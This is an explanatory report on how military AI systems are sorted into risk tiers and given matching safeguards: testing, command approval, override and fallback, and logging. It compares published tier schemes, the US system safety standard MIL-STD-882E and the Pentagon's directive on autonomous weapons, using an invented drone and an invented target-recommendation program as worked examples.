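# Safeguards by Risk Tier in Military AI: Testing, Command Approval, Fallback Modes and Logging

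## Risk tiers in military AI and the four kinds of safeguard

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from forecasting demand for spare parts to steering missiles onto ships. A bad forecast wastes money, while a missile that goes wrong can kill people nobody meant to attack. Some governments therefore sort military AI systems into risk tiers, based on the harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. A system's tier determines the safeguards it needs. Systems in higher tiers usually face more testing, need approval from more senior people, and must meet stricter requirements for ways to stop them and for records of what they did.

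Sorting military AI systems by risk mainly helps direct effort to where it is most needed. Panwar (2024), in *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, argues that a single set of safeguards would be too lenient for the most dangerous systems and too strict for the harmless ones. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army, expects that applying the strictest measures to every system would delay low-risk projects and reduce the attention that high-risk ones get, though he grants that this approach, which some people prefer, has some intuitive appeal.

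The best-known law built on tiers is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists its four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans social scoring and treats software that sorts job applications as high risk. It does not cover systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, under Article 2(3), which Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes. The Act's *Recital 24* explains this exclusion by citing the special character of defence policy and stating that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The Act does apply to a military system that is later used for police work or that a company sells for both purposes.

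Even for civilian systems, the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties in June 2026, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. They will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems inside other products.

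Armed forces have had to write their own risk tiers, and few publish them. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan (2024) reported finding no formal risk-management architecture for military AI in the United States or anywhere else, and described the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as the only public document of its kind. Britain and Japan have published rules since then. Evidence about practice still comes mainly from the United States, Britain and Israel, because little is public elsewhere.

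### Shanahan's five tiers

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in intelligence work, and later of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The 2024 article proposes a five-tier hierarchy. Panwar devised the original model, and a group of soldiers, diplomats, lawyers and weapon designers from several countries refined it in unofficial talks.

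A system's risk tier depends first on whether it is a weapon or a decision-support system, which is software that recommends, ranks or plans while a person makes the decision. Weapons go into the upper three tiers and decision-support systems into the lower two.

| Level | Tier | Typical system | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excessive-risk weapons | AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons | Off limits |
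| 2 | High-risk weapons | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon | High |
| 3 | Medium-risk weapons | A purely defensive autonomous weapon | Intermediate |
| 4 | Critical decision support | A generative model that plans attack options | Intermediate |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software | Low |

The last column gives common terms for comparing national rules that divide the scale differently. "High" means level 2, and "intermediate" means levels 3 and 4 together. Level 1 needs no list of safeguards because it covers weapons that states should not use, or perhaps even develop. Shanahan knew of no such weapons in service or in development. Levels 2 and 3 both require rigorous testing of the AI by itself, the weapon that carries it and the networks around it, with more stringent measures at level 2. Level 4 also calls for thorough testing, though Shanahan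 allows that commanders might tolerate more risk there than with a weapon. Level 5 systems still need enough testing to show that they work.

Much of the sorting depends on autonomy, and the usual definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or discrete target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to engage any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the instruction specifies a type of target and not a discrete group.

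Shanahan names several other properties that help to place a weapon in a risk tier. They include its lethality, whether it mainly attacks or defends, and whether its effects are reversible. A jammed radio, unlike a burnt-out truck, recovers when the jamming ends. Nuclear weapons rank above others because of their destructive potential. The remaining property is network design. A platform-centric weapon carries everything it needs in one machine, a network-centric weapon is one whose final decision to engage is made outside the machine, and a swarm consists of many machines acting together. According to Panwar, each design has its own problem. Self-contained machines that move are hard to control, large networks become complex, and nobody fully understands how a swarm's behaviour emerges from its members.

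Panwar's version omits reversibility and has five parameters, whose values combine in 108 ways. These combinations reduce to ten classes of weapon, because autonomy outweighs nearly everything else. A fully autonomous weapon is high risk by default, but medium risk if its role is purely defensive and unacceptable if it carries a nuclear warhead. Panwar tried the scheme on more than 25 existing weapons, using public information and some assumptions. Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence came out as medium risk because it is purely defensive, and so did the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone, because it is semi-autonomous.

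The two generals disagree mainly about which weapons belong at level 1. Panwar puts every fully autonomous weapon that seeks out human beings there, citing the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Shanahan's examples for level 1 are nuclear launch and lethal autonomous weapons that can keep learning after they enter service (online learning), while other autonomous weapons, even lethal ones, would normally go to level 2 or 3. Shanahan also wants assessors to weigh urgency, the maturity of the technology and the consequences of doing without the system, so two competent staffs could put the same weapon at different levels.

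### Two reference systems

Rules on paper are easier to compare when they apply to the same objects. Two invented systems will serve.

The vehicle-hunting drone is an armed aircraft that searches an area for military vehicles, recognises them with its own cameras and software, and strikes them without human approval. It is at level 2, the high tier, because it is lethal, offensive, fully autonomous and self-contained, and its effects are irreversible. It is not in Panwar's level 1 because it looks for vehicles, even though people sit in them. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is a similar real weapon. According to a 2021 UN report, it hunted down fighters in Libya on its own. Panwar rated the Kargu-2 as high risk, setting aside disputed reports of face recognition that would have moved it to level 1. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes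 that the manufacturer denies the drone acted autonomously.

Small changes would put the vehicle-hunting drone at a different risk level. It would be semi-autonomous and belong at level 3 if it had to wait for an operator to select each target, and it would belong at level 1 if its software kept learning between strikes. Orders can matter as much as engineering. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly operate under a procedure that requires an operator to approve every attack. The same article poses a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected.

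Panwar adds that a weapon's tier is hard to check from outside. Autonomy usually sits in software, and a user can switch it from one mode to another while an observer may see no difference. Only the developer and the user know the true level. The weapon's owner therefore declares its tier, and the value of that declaration depends on the owner's honesty.

The other reference system, the target-recommendation program, combines intelligence from many sources, ranks possible targets and presents them to a commander, who decides whether to attack. The program itself does not fire weapons. Panwar's example of critical decision support is a tool that suggests attack options in a tactical setting, so the program belongs at level 4, in the intermediate tier. The main worry at this level is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without examining it. Panwar would like such software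 to explain its recommendations, but considers the techniques for this immature and for now relies on training commanders to trust the software neither too much nor too little.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Rules attach four kinds of safeguard to these tiers: testing before use, command approval, override and fallback, and logging with incident reporting. None is unique to AI. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) reviewed the procedures that armed forces already apply to weapons and equipment and found a precedent for each safeguard.

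**Testing before use.** The military term for this is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which covers all the work of showing that a system meets its requirements and its users' needs. It should catch systems that perform well where their makers tried them but badly where soldiers use them. Software that learns from data is prone to this failure because it can break down suddenly on cases unlike those it learned from. For example, a vehicle-hunting drone that has only ever seen tanks in open desert may not cope with tractors in a village. Testing should therefore also establish the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has been shown to work acceptably. For AI, Persi Paoli and Afina would add adversarial testing, in which testers try to fool the system, and checks for bias.

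*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises the testing methods favoured by AI companies, which measure a model's general abilities or have experts try to provoke bad behaviour. It argues that these methods are a weak substitute for TEVV, which assesses whether a system is fit for a particular military purpose. The distinction matters for the target-recommendation program because a high score on general reasoning is a poor guide to how often it would mistake a clinic for a command post. It also explains why both generals are strict about weapons that learn in service, since such a weapon can change into something that nobody tested.

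**Command approval.** However good the tests, some risk remains even when the planned controls are in place and working, and somebody has to accept this residual risk. An authorisation gate is a point at which a named official or commander must approve before development, fielding or use can continue. Gates guard against a system entering service, or being used for a new kind of mission, before someone with the proper authority has considered the danger. Rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force, can also contain a gate. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that a person should ordinarily confirm a target before a lethal attack. A more senior commander could authorise operation without that confirmation, for example on a warship facing a swarm of drones. Many rules also allow a waiver, which is formal permission to skip a required safeguard. Granting a waiver means accepting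 risk, so it matters who may do so.

One gate, the legal weapons review, is a treaty obligation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check that a new weapon can be used lawfully. The United States has not joined, but Shanahan writes from experience that its lawyers review a weapon throughout its life. The duty does not depend on the risk tier because it covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare, though it is open to argument whether that includes software that only recommends targets. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that Article 36 is currently suited to regulating autonomous weapons, because its content is so thin.

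**Override and fallback.** Manual override lets an operator cancel or replace what the system is doing. A fallback mode is what the system does when it fails, loses contact or leaves its operational design domain. Both are meant to stop an error that has already begun, but they cover different situations. An override needs a working link, an operator who has noticed the problem, and enough time to act. Panwar doubts that these conditions will hold in a fast battle, and therefore classes a weapon as fully autonomous if a person only supervises it.

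When the enemy jams the radio, the fallback mode is the only safeguard left. Persi Paoli and Afina point to several armies' procedures for drones that lose their signal or must make an emergency landing. Blanchard and colleagues list limits on geographical area and operating time among the technical measures that reduce risk. The ideal fallback is a safe stop, which ends the activity without causing further harm. This is difficult for the vehicle-hunting drone, because it could land beside a road with a live warhead and still be dangerous. Stopping the target-recommendation program is technically trivial, since the commander can reject the recommendation or the staff can go back to working by hand, provided that they still know how and have the time.

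**Logging and incident reporting.** Logging is the automatic recording of inputs, outputs, versions and user actions, so that events can be reconstructed. Incident reporting notifies people who can act on a failure. Without them, the same fault can recur in another unit, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether the software, the data or the commander was at fault. Persi Paoli and Afina want AI systems to produce detailed audit trails and operations rooms to keep a logbook of every order concerning those systems, partly to help investigate alleged violations of the laws of war. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys its log, unless it has already transmitted the data. For the target-recommendation program, a useful log would show what the software produced, what the commander saw and how long the commander spent on it.

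### Objections to sorting by risk

Sorting weapons by risk requires estimating that risk, and for new weapons the likelihood of harm is largely unknown. Blanchard and colleagues use a standard risk matrix. One axis gives the severity of harm in five steps, from minimal to major, and the other gives its likelihood from 0 to 1 in five equal bands. Each cell is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. In their illustration, moderate harm is rated low when its likelihood is between 0.2 and 0.4, and high above that. They concede that the likelihoods are subjective, so two regulators may rate the same weapon differently, and developers who notice this may dismiss the exercise as arbitrary. The ratings also depend on where the bands are divided. The same illustration rates serious harm as negligible whenever its likelihood is below 0.2, and few people living near the target would accept that rating.

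Their remedy is to grade the evidence behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, and to adjust the rating accordingly. If assessors put the chance of a drone striking the wrong target in the lowest band on weak evidence, that risk may deserve the same rating as one in the next band up with strong evidence. This keeps assessors from treating a guess as a measurement, but the missing data still has to come from trials and logs. The problem affects the five-tier hierarchy less than the matrix, because Panwar sorts weapons mainly by how bad the consequences of a malfunction would be. An army can put the vehicle-hunting drone at level 2 without knowing how often it will mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but it needs that number later, when a commander decides whether to accept the residual risk.

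Then there is the matter of who decides how much risk is tolerable. Defence ministries, soldiers, humanitarian organisations and civilians near the fighting all have a stake, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that defining a global community to settle it is difficult. They propose a forum of all these parties, which could start from principles that already have wide support, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants and keeping harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. To structure the bargaining they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

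W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is the degree to which a weapon interferes with a principle, and A is the abstract weight of that principle. C is the concrete importance of the interest that the weapon serves, such as national security, and B is the abstract weight of that interest. A high W favours protecting the principle, and a low W favours using the weapon. With invented values of 4 for I and 2 for C, and equal abstract weights, W is 2. Swapping the two values gives a W of 0.5. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign real values because there is no consensus on them and any figures could look arbitrary, so the parties would still have to argue over what the values should be.

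Such a forum seems a long way off. Panwar observed that years of UN talks had produced eleven guiding principles but no consensus on binding rules. Meanwhile, national forces settle the question internally by specifying which officials may accept which risks. This is administratively workable, but civilians in the place where the weapon will operate carry much of the risk and have no part in the decision.

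The most important practical objection concerns decision support. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon, because engineers can add autonomous functions to almost anything. Some of these functions, such as route planning, worry few people. But software that only advises may escape regulation because a human remains in charge, even when its use leads to many more civilian deaths. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, also treat AI decision support as an added risk when leaders decide whether to resort to force. Governments have not agreed how to handle decision support. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, sets out three options: adding it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process,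 or taking no specific approach.

The five-tier hierarchy partly answers this objection. It covers decision support, but it ranks every such system below every weapon. Panwar treats these level 4 systems as the easier case because they are not meant for targeting and have a human in the loop. But a program that recommends targets is used for targeting, and a human in the loop is a safeguard only to the extent that the commander scrutinizes the recommendations. Scale also counts against the low ranking, because a one-way drone can make its mistake only once, while a program that serves a whole headquarters can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of recommendations.

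Conn and colleagues would assess each capability separately. They propose a public international database listing what a capability does, its intended uses, the programming behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep a fuller and mostly confidential record for each system, covering every stage from design to deployment and the people responsible. Their worked example is face recognition, and they want testers to explain, among other things, what a recognition rate of 96% means. If it means that the software errs on 4% of faces, and it scans 10,000 people of whom ten are wanted, it will raise about 400 false alarms for roughly ten correct ones. The arithmetic is the same whether the software runs in a drone or in a program that advises a commander, and a scheme that classifies risk only by type of system could miss that. The database would not set the level of risk that requires a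 general's approval, so an armed force that adopted it would still have to draw up tiers of some kind.

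## The US system safety standard: how much testing each level of software risk requires

Shanahan's tiers call for rigorous testing of weapons and thorough testing of critical decision support, but they don't specify how much testing either word means. American weapons programmes have a more exact rule in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The standard sets out a method for finding and reducing hazards in any military system. For software, the amount of analysis and testing depends on the harm the software could cause and the control it has over the hardware.

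Revision E is still in force, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial index of standards, lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the most current version. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and made reducing it one of the standard's aims. Hales listed no change to the risk tables. A Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*. A revision F will follow only if the group recommends one and the Defense Standardization Council approves it.

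The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires a programme's lead systems engineer to use the method. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the department, now called the Department of War, still lists the instruction without amendment.

### Rating a hazard

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Programme staff rate each hazard separately, so one drone may have dozens of ratings. These ratings are separate from the tier of the whole system.

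Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. A marginal mishap causes someone to miss at least one working day, or causes a loss between $100,000 and $1 million. Anything smaller is negligible. Environmental damage has its own grades, from irreversible and significant down to minimal.

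A hazard that could cause even one death falls in the highest severity category, catastrophic. A drone that could kill a single bystander gets the same severity rating as one that could destroy a full hospital, so severity does little to distinguish weapons by risk.

The standard has five probability levels for hazards that still exist. The figures in the table are examples from an appendix, and a programme without data may use the verbal descriptions instead.

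| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

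A sixth level, eliminated, is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. A hazard that could kill someone rates at least medium until they remove it.

The probability also depends on the unit over which the programme measures it. Suppose the target-recommendation program makes a fatal error once in 2,000 recommendations and produces 200 a day. The error counts as remote and the risk as serious if the programme measures probability per recommendation. The chance of at least one such error in a month of 6,000 recommendations is about 95%, so measuring by month makes the error frequent and the risk high. The appendix allows many units, including missile firings, flight hours and years of service. Programmes must document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which unit they chose.

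When designers cannot eliminate a hazard, they must try the remaining remedies in order of effectiveness: design changes, devices that interrupt the mishap, warnings, and finally procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. This counts against Panwar's reliance on training to guard commanders against automation bias.

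### From control and severity to a level of rigour

For software, the standard replaces probability with a software control category, which reflects how much the software controls and what could stop it in time. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve will stick because thousands of similar valves have been in service, but software is usually written for one application and has no such history. Combining the category with severity gives a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

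| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect an error and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
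| 4. Influential: supplies information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the category names "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but with different meanings. A weapon that an operator supervises and can stop is autonomous under the directive, but it could be semi-autonomous under the safety standard if the operator could intervene in time. Categories 2 and 3 also include some software that only displays or generates information, which matters for decision support.

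The index fixes the level of rigour, meaning the depth and breadth of the analysis and testing that the programme must carry out.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk if the work is unfinished | Who may accept that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious | Program executive officer level |
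| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium | Programme manager |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low | Programme manager |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter | Nobody needs to |

These are minimum tasks, and programmes decide most of the detail. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on carrying them out. An appendix to the standard suggests code walkthroughs, independent reviews, testing with out-of-range inputs and rerunning old tests after a change.

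The programme uses the results of these tasks to reassess the hazard, because finishing them does not by itself make the software acceptable. In the appendix's example, the risk level depends on how many independent safeguards would remain to prevent a software defect from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if none remain, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain.

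### The two reference systems in the tables

The hazard for the vehicle-hunting drone is that it could mistake a bus for a troop carrier and strike it. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. The recognition software chooses the target and triggers the attack without anyone approving the strike. If no independent mechanism can catch the mistake in time, the software is in category 1 and its index is 1. The programme must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

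Suppose the designers add a separate computer that can abort the attack in time. The software moves to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the severity is still catastrophic, so the programme must do the same analysis. With the abort computer, however, the later assessment would rate a defect in the recognition software as a serious risk instead of a high one, because one independent interlock would remain. To lower the index to 2, the designers would have to provide independent backups for each hazard and require an operator to complete each attack command.

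The target-recommendation program is harder to classify. The hazard is that it identifies a clinic as a command post, the commander approves the strike and patients die. The severity is again catastrophic, but the control category depends on how much protection the commander actually provides.

The software belongs in category 3, which expressly includes software that generates "safety-critical" information for critical decisions, because its information could get people killed. The index is therefore 2, and the design needs analysis. An assessor who trusts the commander's judgement would probably choose category 4, because the software only informs a decision. The index would then be 3, and the programme could skip analysis of the design and code. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal and negligible mishaps.

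Category 3 also assumes several independent safeguards for each hazard, such as a separate intelligence source that would reveal the clinic. If there are none, and the commander approves most recommendations within seconds, the software comes close to controlling the weapon. An assessor could then argue for category 2 and an index of 1, the same as for the drone. The definition of category 2 is an awkward fit because the program has no direct authority over hardware, but the definitions of the milder categories are awkward fits too.

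Under these tables, unlike the five-tier hierarchy, the program and the drone can require equal rigour, depending on whether the commander's check works. An assessor must judge whether the check will work before the software enters service, when there may be little evidence of how commanders will behave under pressure.

### Accepting the risk instead of doing the work

If a programme leaves required tasks undone, it must record the missing work as a risk at the level shown in the table. For the drone, that is a high risk, even if no test has revealed a fault. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment for an official to accept. Accepting the risk is in effect a waiver, but it leaves a record of the risk level and the official's decision.

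Under the 2020 instruction, only the component acquisition executive (the top buying official of a military department or agency) or that official's Pentagon-wide superior may accept a high risk. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. In both cases, a user representative of equivalent rank must agree first. Acceptance must come before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, so a drone may need one decision before its test flights and another before it reaches a combat unit.

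The programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, decides whether to accept medium and low risks. If the target-recommendation program has an index of 3, the manager may skip the analysis and accept the resulting medium risk without the users' formal agreement. If the index were 2, the decision would go one level higher and the users could refuse. The choice between categories 3 and 4 therefore also determines who can stop the programme from skipping the analysis.

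Outsiders cannot easily tell how often programmes accept the risk instead of doing the work, because the decisions are recorded in a hazard tracking system that the contractor and the government can both consult, and the standard's general requirements do not require anyone to publish them. The 62 gaps that DeLuca and Vega reported are faults in the standard's text, so they do not measure compliance.

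### What happens when the software learns

The rigour tasks suit software in which a programmer wrote each rule. In 2023 a speaker at a conference of NDIA, the US defence industry's association, pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Army office that certifies aviation and missile equipment as safe has a similar concern. Its risk assessment techniques and criteria need adapting to new kinds of software, according to DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

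Code analysis, which the standard requires at an index of 1 but not at an index of 2, loses most of its value when the software is a neural network. The code of an image-recognition network mainly performs arithmetic on weights, the numbers set by training. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is correct without learning whether the network will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it covers the weights, but nobody can review millions of them line by line the way they would review instructions.

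*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for testers. Small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, there is usually no formal theory to guarantee how the system will behave, and testers cannot try every condition. An enemy can also look for inputs that fool the model.

Requirements analysis is also harder for trained models. Engineers following the standard's appendix map each safety-significant function to the module of code that performs it. In ordinary software, a rule against firing inside a protected zone might occupy one module, which an engineer can inspect. In a trained model, the ability to tell an ambulance from an armoured car is spread across the weights and depends on the training images. Engineers can write the requirement down and test the finished model against it, but they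 cannot trace it to a particular part of the model.

Recent policy also covers only the software's external behavior. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since September 2026, calls for software requirements that are measurable, testable and traceable to mission-critical functions. A required recognition rate on a specified set of images could meet that demand even if no one knows how the model achieves it.

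A risk acceptance is valid for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, according to an NDIA briefing on the acceptance rules. A retrained model can behave differently even if its code has not changed, so it is hard to call it the same configuration. If a unit retrained the drone every week to recognise new camouflage, a strict reading would require the acquisition executive to decide every week whether to accept a high risk. The standard requires a fresh acceptance when a known hazard proves worse than previously assessed, but the programme must retest the model to find that out.

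Most of the evidence that a trained model is safe has to come from testing, which can require a very large number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 0.05 or less. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000, enough to move a catastrophic hazard from occasional to remote and lower its risk from high to serious. Moving the hazard to improbable, which lowers its risk to medium, takes about three million. The trials must also resemble the battlefield, and Kapusta and colleagues warn that testing may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

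Civil aviation is preparing to limit the use of machine learning. A presentation by SAE International (2025), which writes engineering standards, described a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. Developers could not use the draft standard for functions above a set level of criticality, and it covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service. MIL-STD-882E has no such limit on criticality. A programme may let a trained model control a catastrophic hazard if the right official accepts the risk, even when some of the rigour tasks are unfinished. A limit like the one in the draft would rule out the vehicle-hunting drone, which may explain why an armed force would hesitate to adopt one.

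Current Pentagon guidance fills little of this gap. The September 2026 instruction makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for guidance on AI and machine learning in software, including its safety, but doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* is voluntary, and its questions are not a test that a system must pass before use. The lowest probability band in the guide's own matrix runs from 0 to about 20%. A 15% chance that a drone will hit the wrong vehicle is "very unlikely" on that scale but "frequent" in the safety standard's example figures. The guide's bands are therefore far too coarse for lethal errors, though it may help a staff think about a system's wider effects.

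### Assurance cases

Kapusta and colleagues, from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, propose organising the evidence around claims instead of a fixed list of tasks. They use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs.

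For the vehicle-hunting drone, one smaller claim might be that it does not attack buses in the region where it will operate. The evidence could include the origin of the training images, error rates on local vehicles, attempts to fool the cameras with painted patterns and trials of the abort computer. A reviewer can then judge whether this evidence supports the claim. If every test image was taken in summer, the evidence does not support the claim for other seasons, no matter how many analyses the programme has completed.

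The work has three phases. Developers first prepare by describing the system and its scope, defining the claims and agreeing how reviewers will judge the evidence. They then establish assurance by testing, correcting faults and retesting until the responsible people accept the assurance case. After fielding, they maintain assurance by monitoring for changes in performance or input data and reassessing the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. The framework treats retraining as a managed modification, so the programme must plan for it before the first model enters service.

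An assurance case can also expose faults that separate groups of specialists miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both may approve the robot even though a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A single argument that the robot will move safely would need evidence from both groups.

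The weakness of the approach is that it leaves much to its users. It does not specify test methods, required performance, an acceptable level of risk or which officials must give approval. Developers set the criteria by which others will judge their system, with guidance from their own organisation, so a developer in a hurry could choose modest claims and prove them thoroughly. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that putting the approach into practice requires more detail on its steps and how they fit existing policy.

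The framework is meant to work alongside existing safety processes, and the combination looks more promising than either alone. The criticality index could still determine how demanding the case must be and who must accept it, while the claims would direct testing towards what the model has learned. Somebody would have to write the missing rule for an index of 1, specifying what evidence about a trained model can replace code analysis and how much of it is enough. Without that rule, a programme manager could present a complete code review of the drone's recognition software as meeting the required level of rigour, and the acquisition executive would see no unfinished work to accept.

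## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: senior review, waivers and stopping rules

The system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, leaves decisions about risk mostly to the officials who buy weapons. For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon also requires approval through a senior review, which involves its top policy official and the second-highest officer in the US armed forces. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, and sets the rules for this review. It also sets technical duties for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including compliance with MIL-STD-882E, whether or not they need senior review.

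The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to what some news reports suggest. The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That flexibility suits a rule covering everything from missile interceptors to attack drones, but it gives reviewers no fixed limit to apply to a design.

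### Which weapons need senior review

The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons and treats operator-supervised weapons as a subclass of the autonomous ones. These are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. An example would be a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it.

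The semi-autonomous class even includes homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch, as long as the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker turns on. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how well its crew aims it.

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The other exemptions are for:

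- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

In all three cases the weapon may select only materiel (equipment) as targets. An automatic gun on a base's perimeter would need senior review if it selected people as targets, even if a guard supervised it.

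In Shanahan's hierarchy, most of the exempt weapons are at level 3, so senior review applies mainly to level 2. But a purely defensive weapon that nobody supervises would also be at level 3, and it would need the review.

The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. That intent is hard to establish when the weapon's software can do more than its orders allow, as with Anduril's Altius drones. The directive requires review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but exempts those with no mode in which they are "intended" to be autonomous. A programme office could argue that an autonomous mode it does not plan to use does not count.

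Pentagon acquisition guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover without the senior approvals. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when an armed service or agency asks.

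### The two reference systems in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Under this flowchart, the vehicle-hunting drone needs review before formal development and again before fielding. No earlier approval covers it, and it is not limited to semi-autonomous use. It attacks, so neither defensive exemption applies, and its warhead rules out the exemption for non-lethal force.

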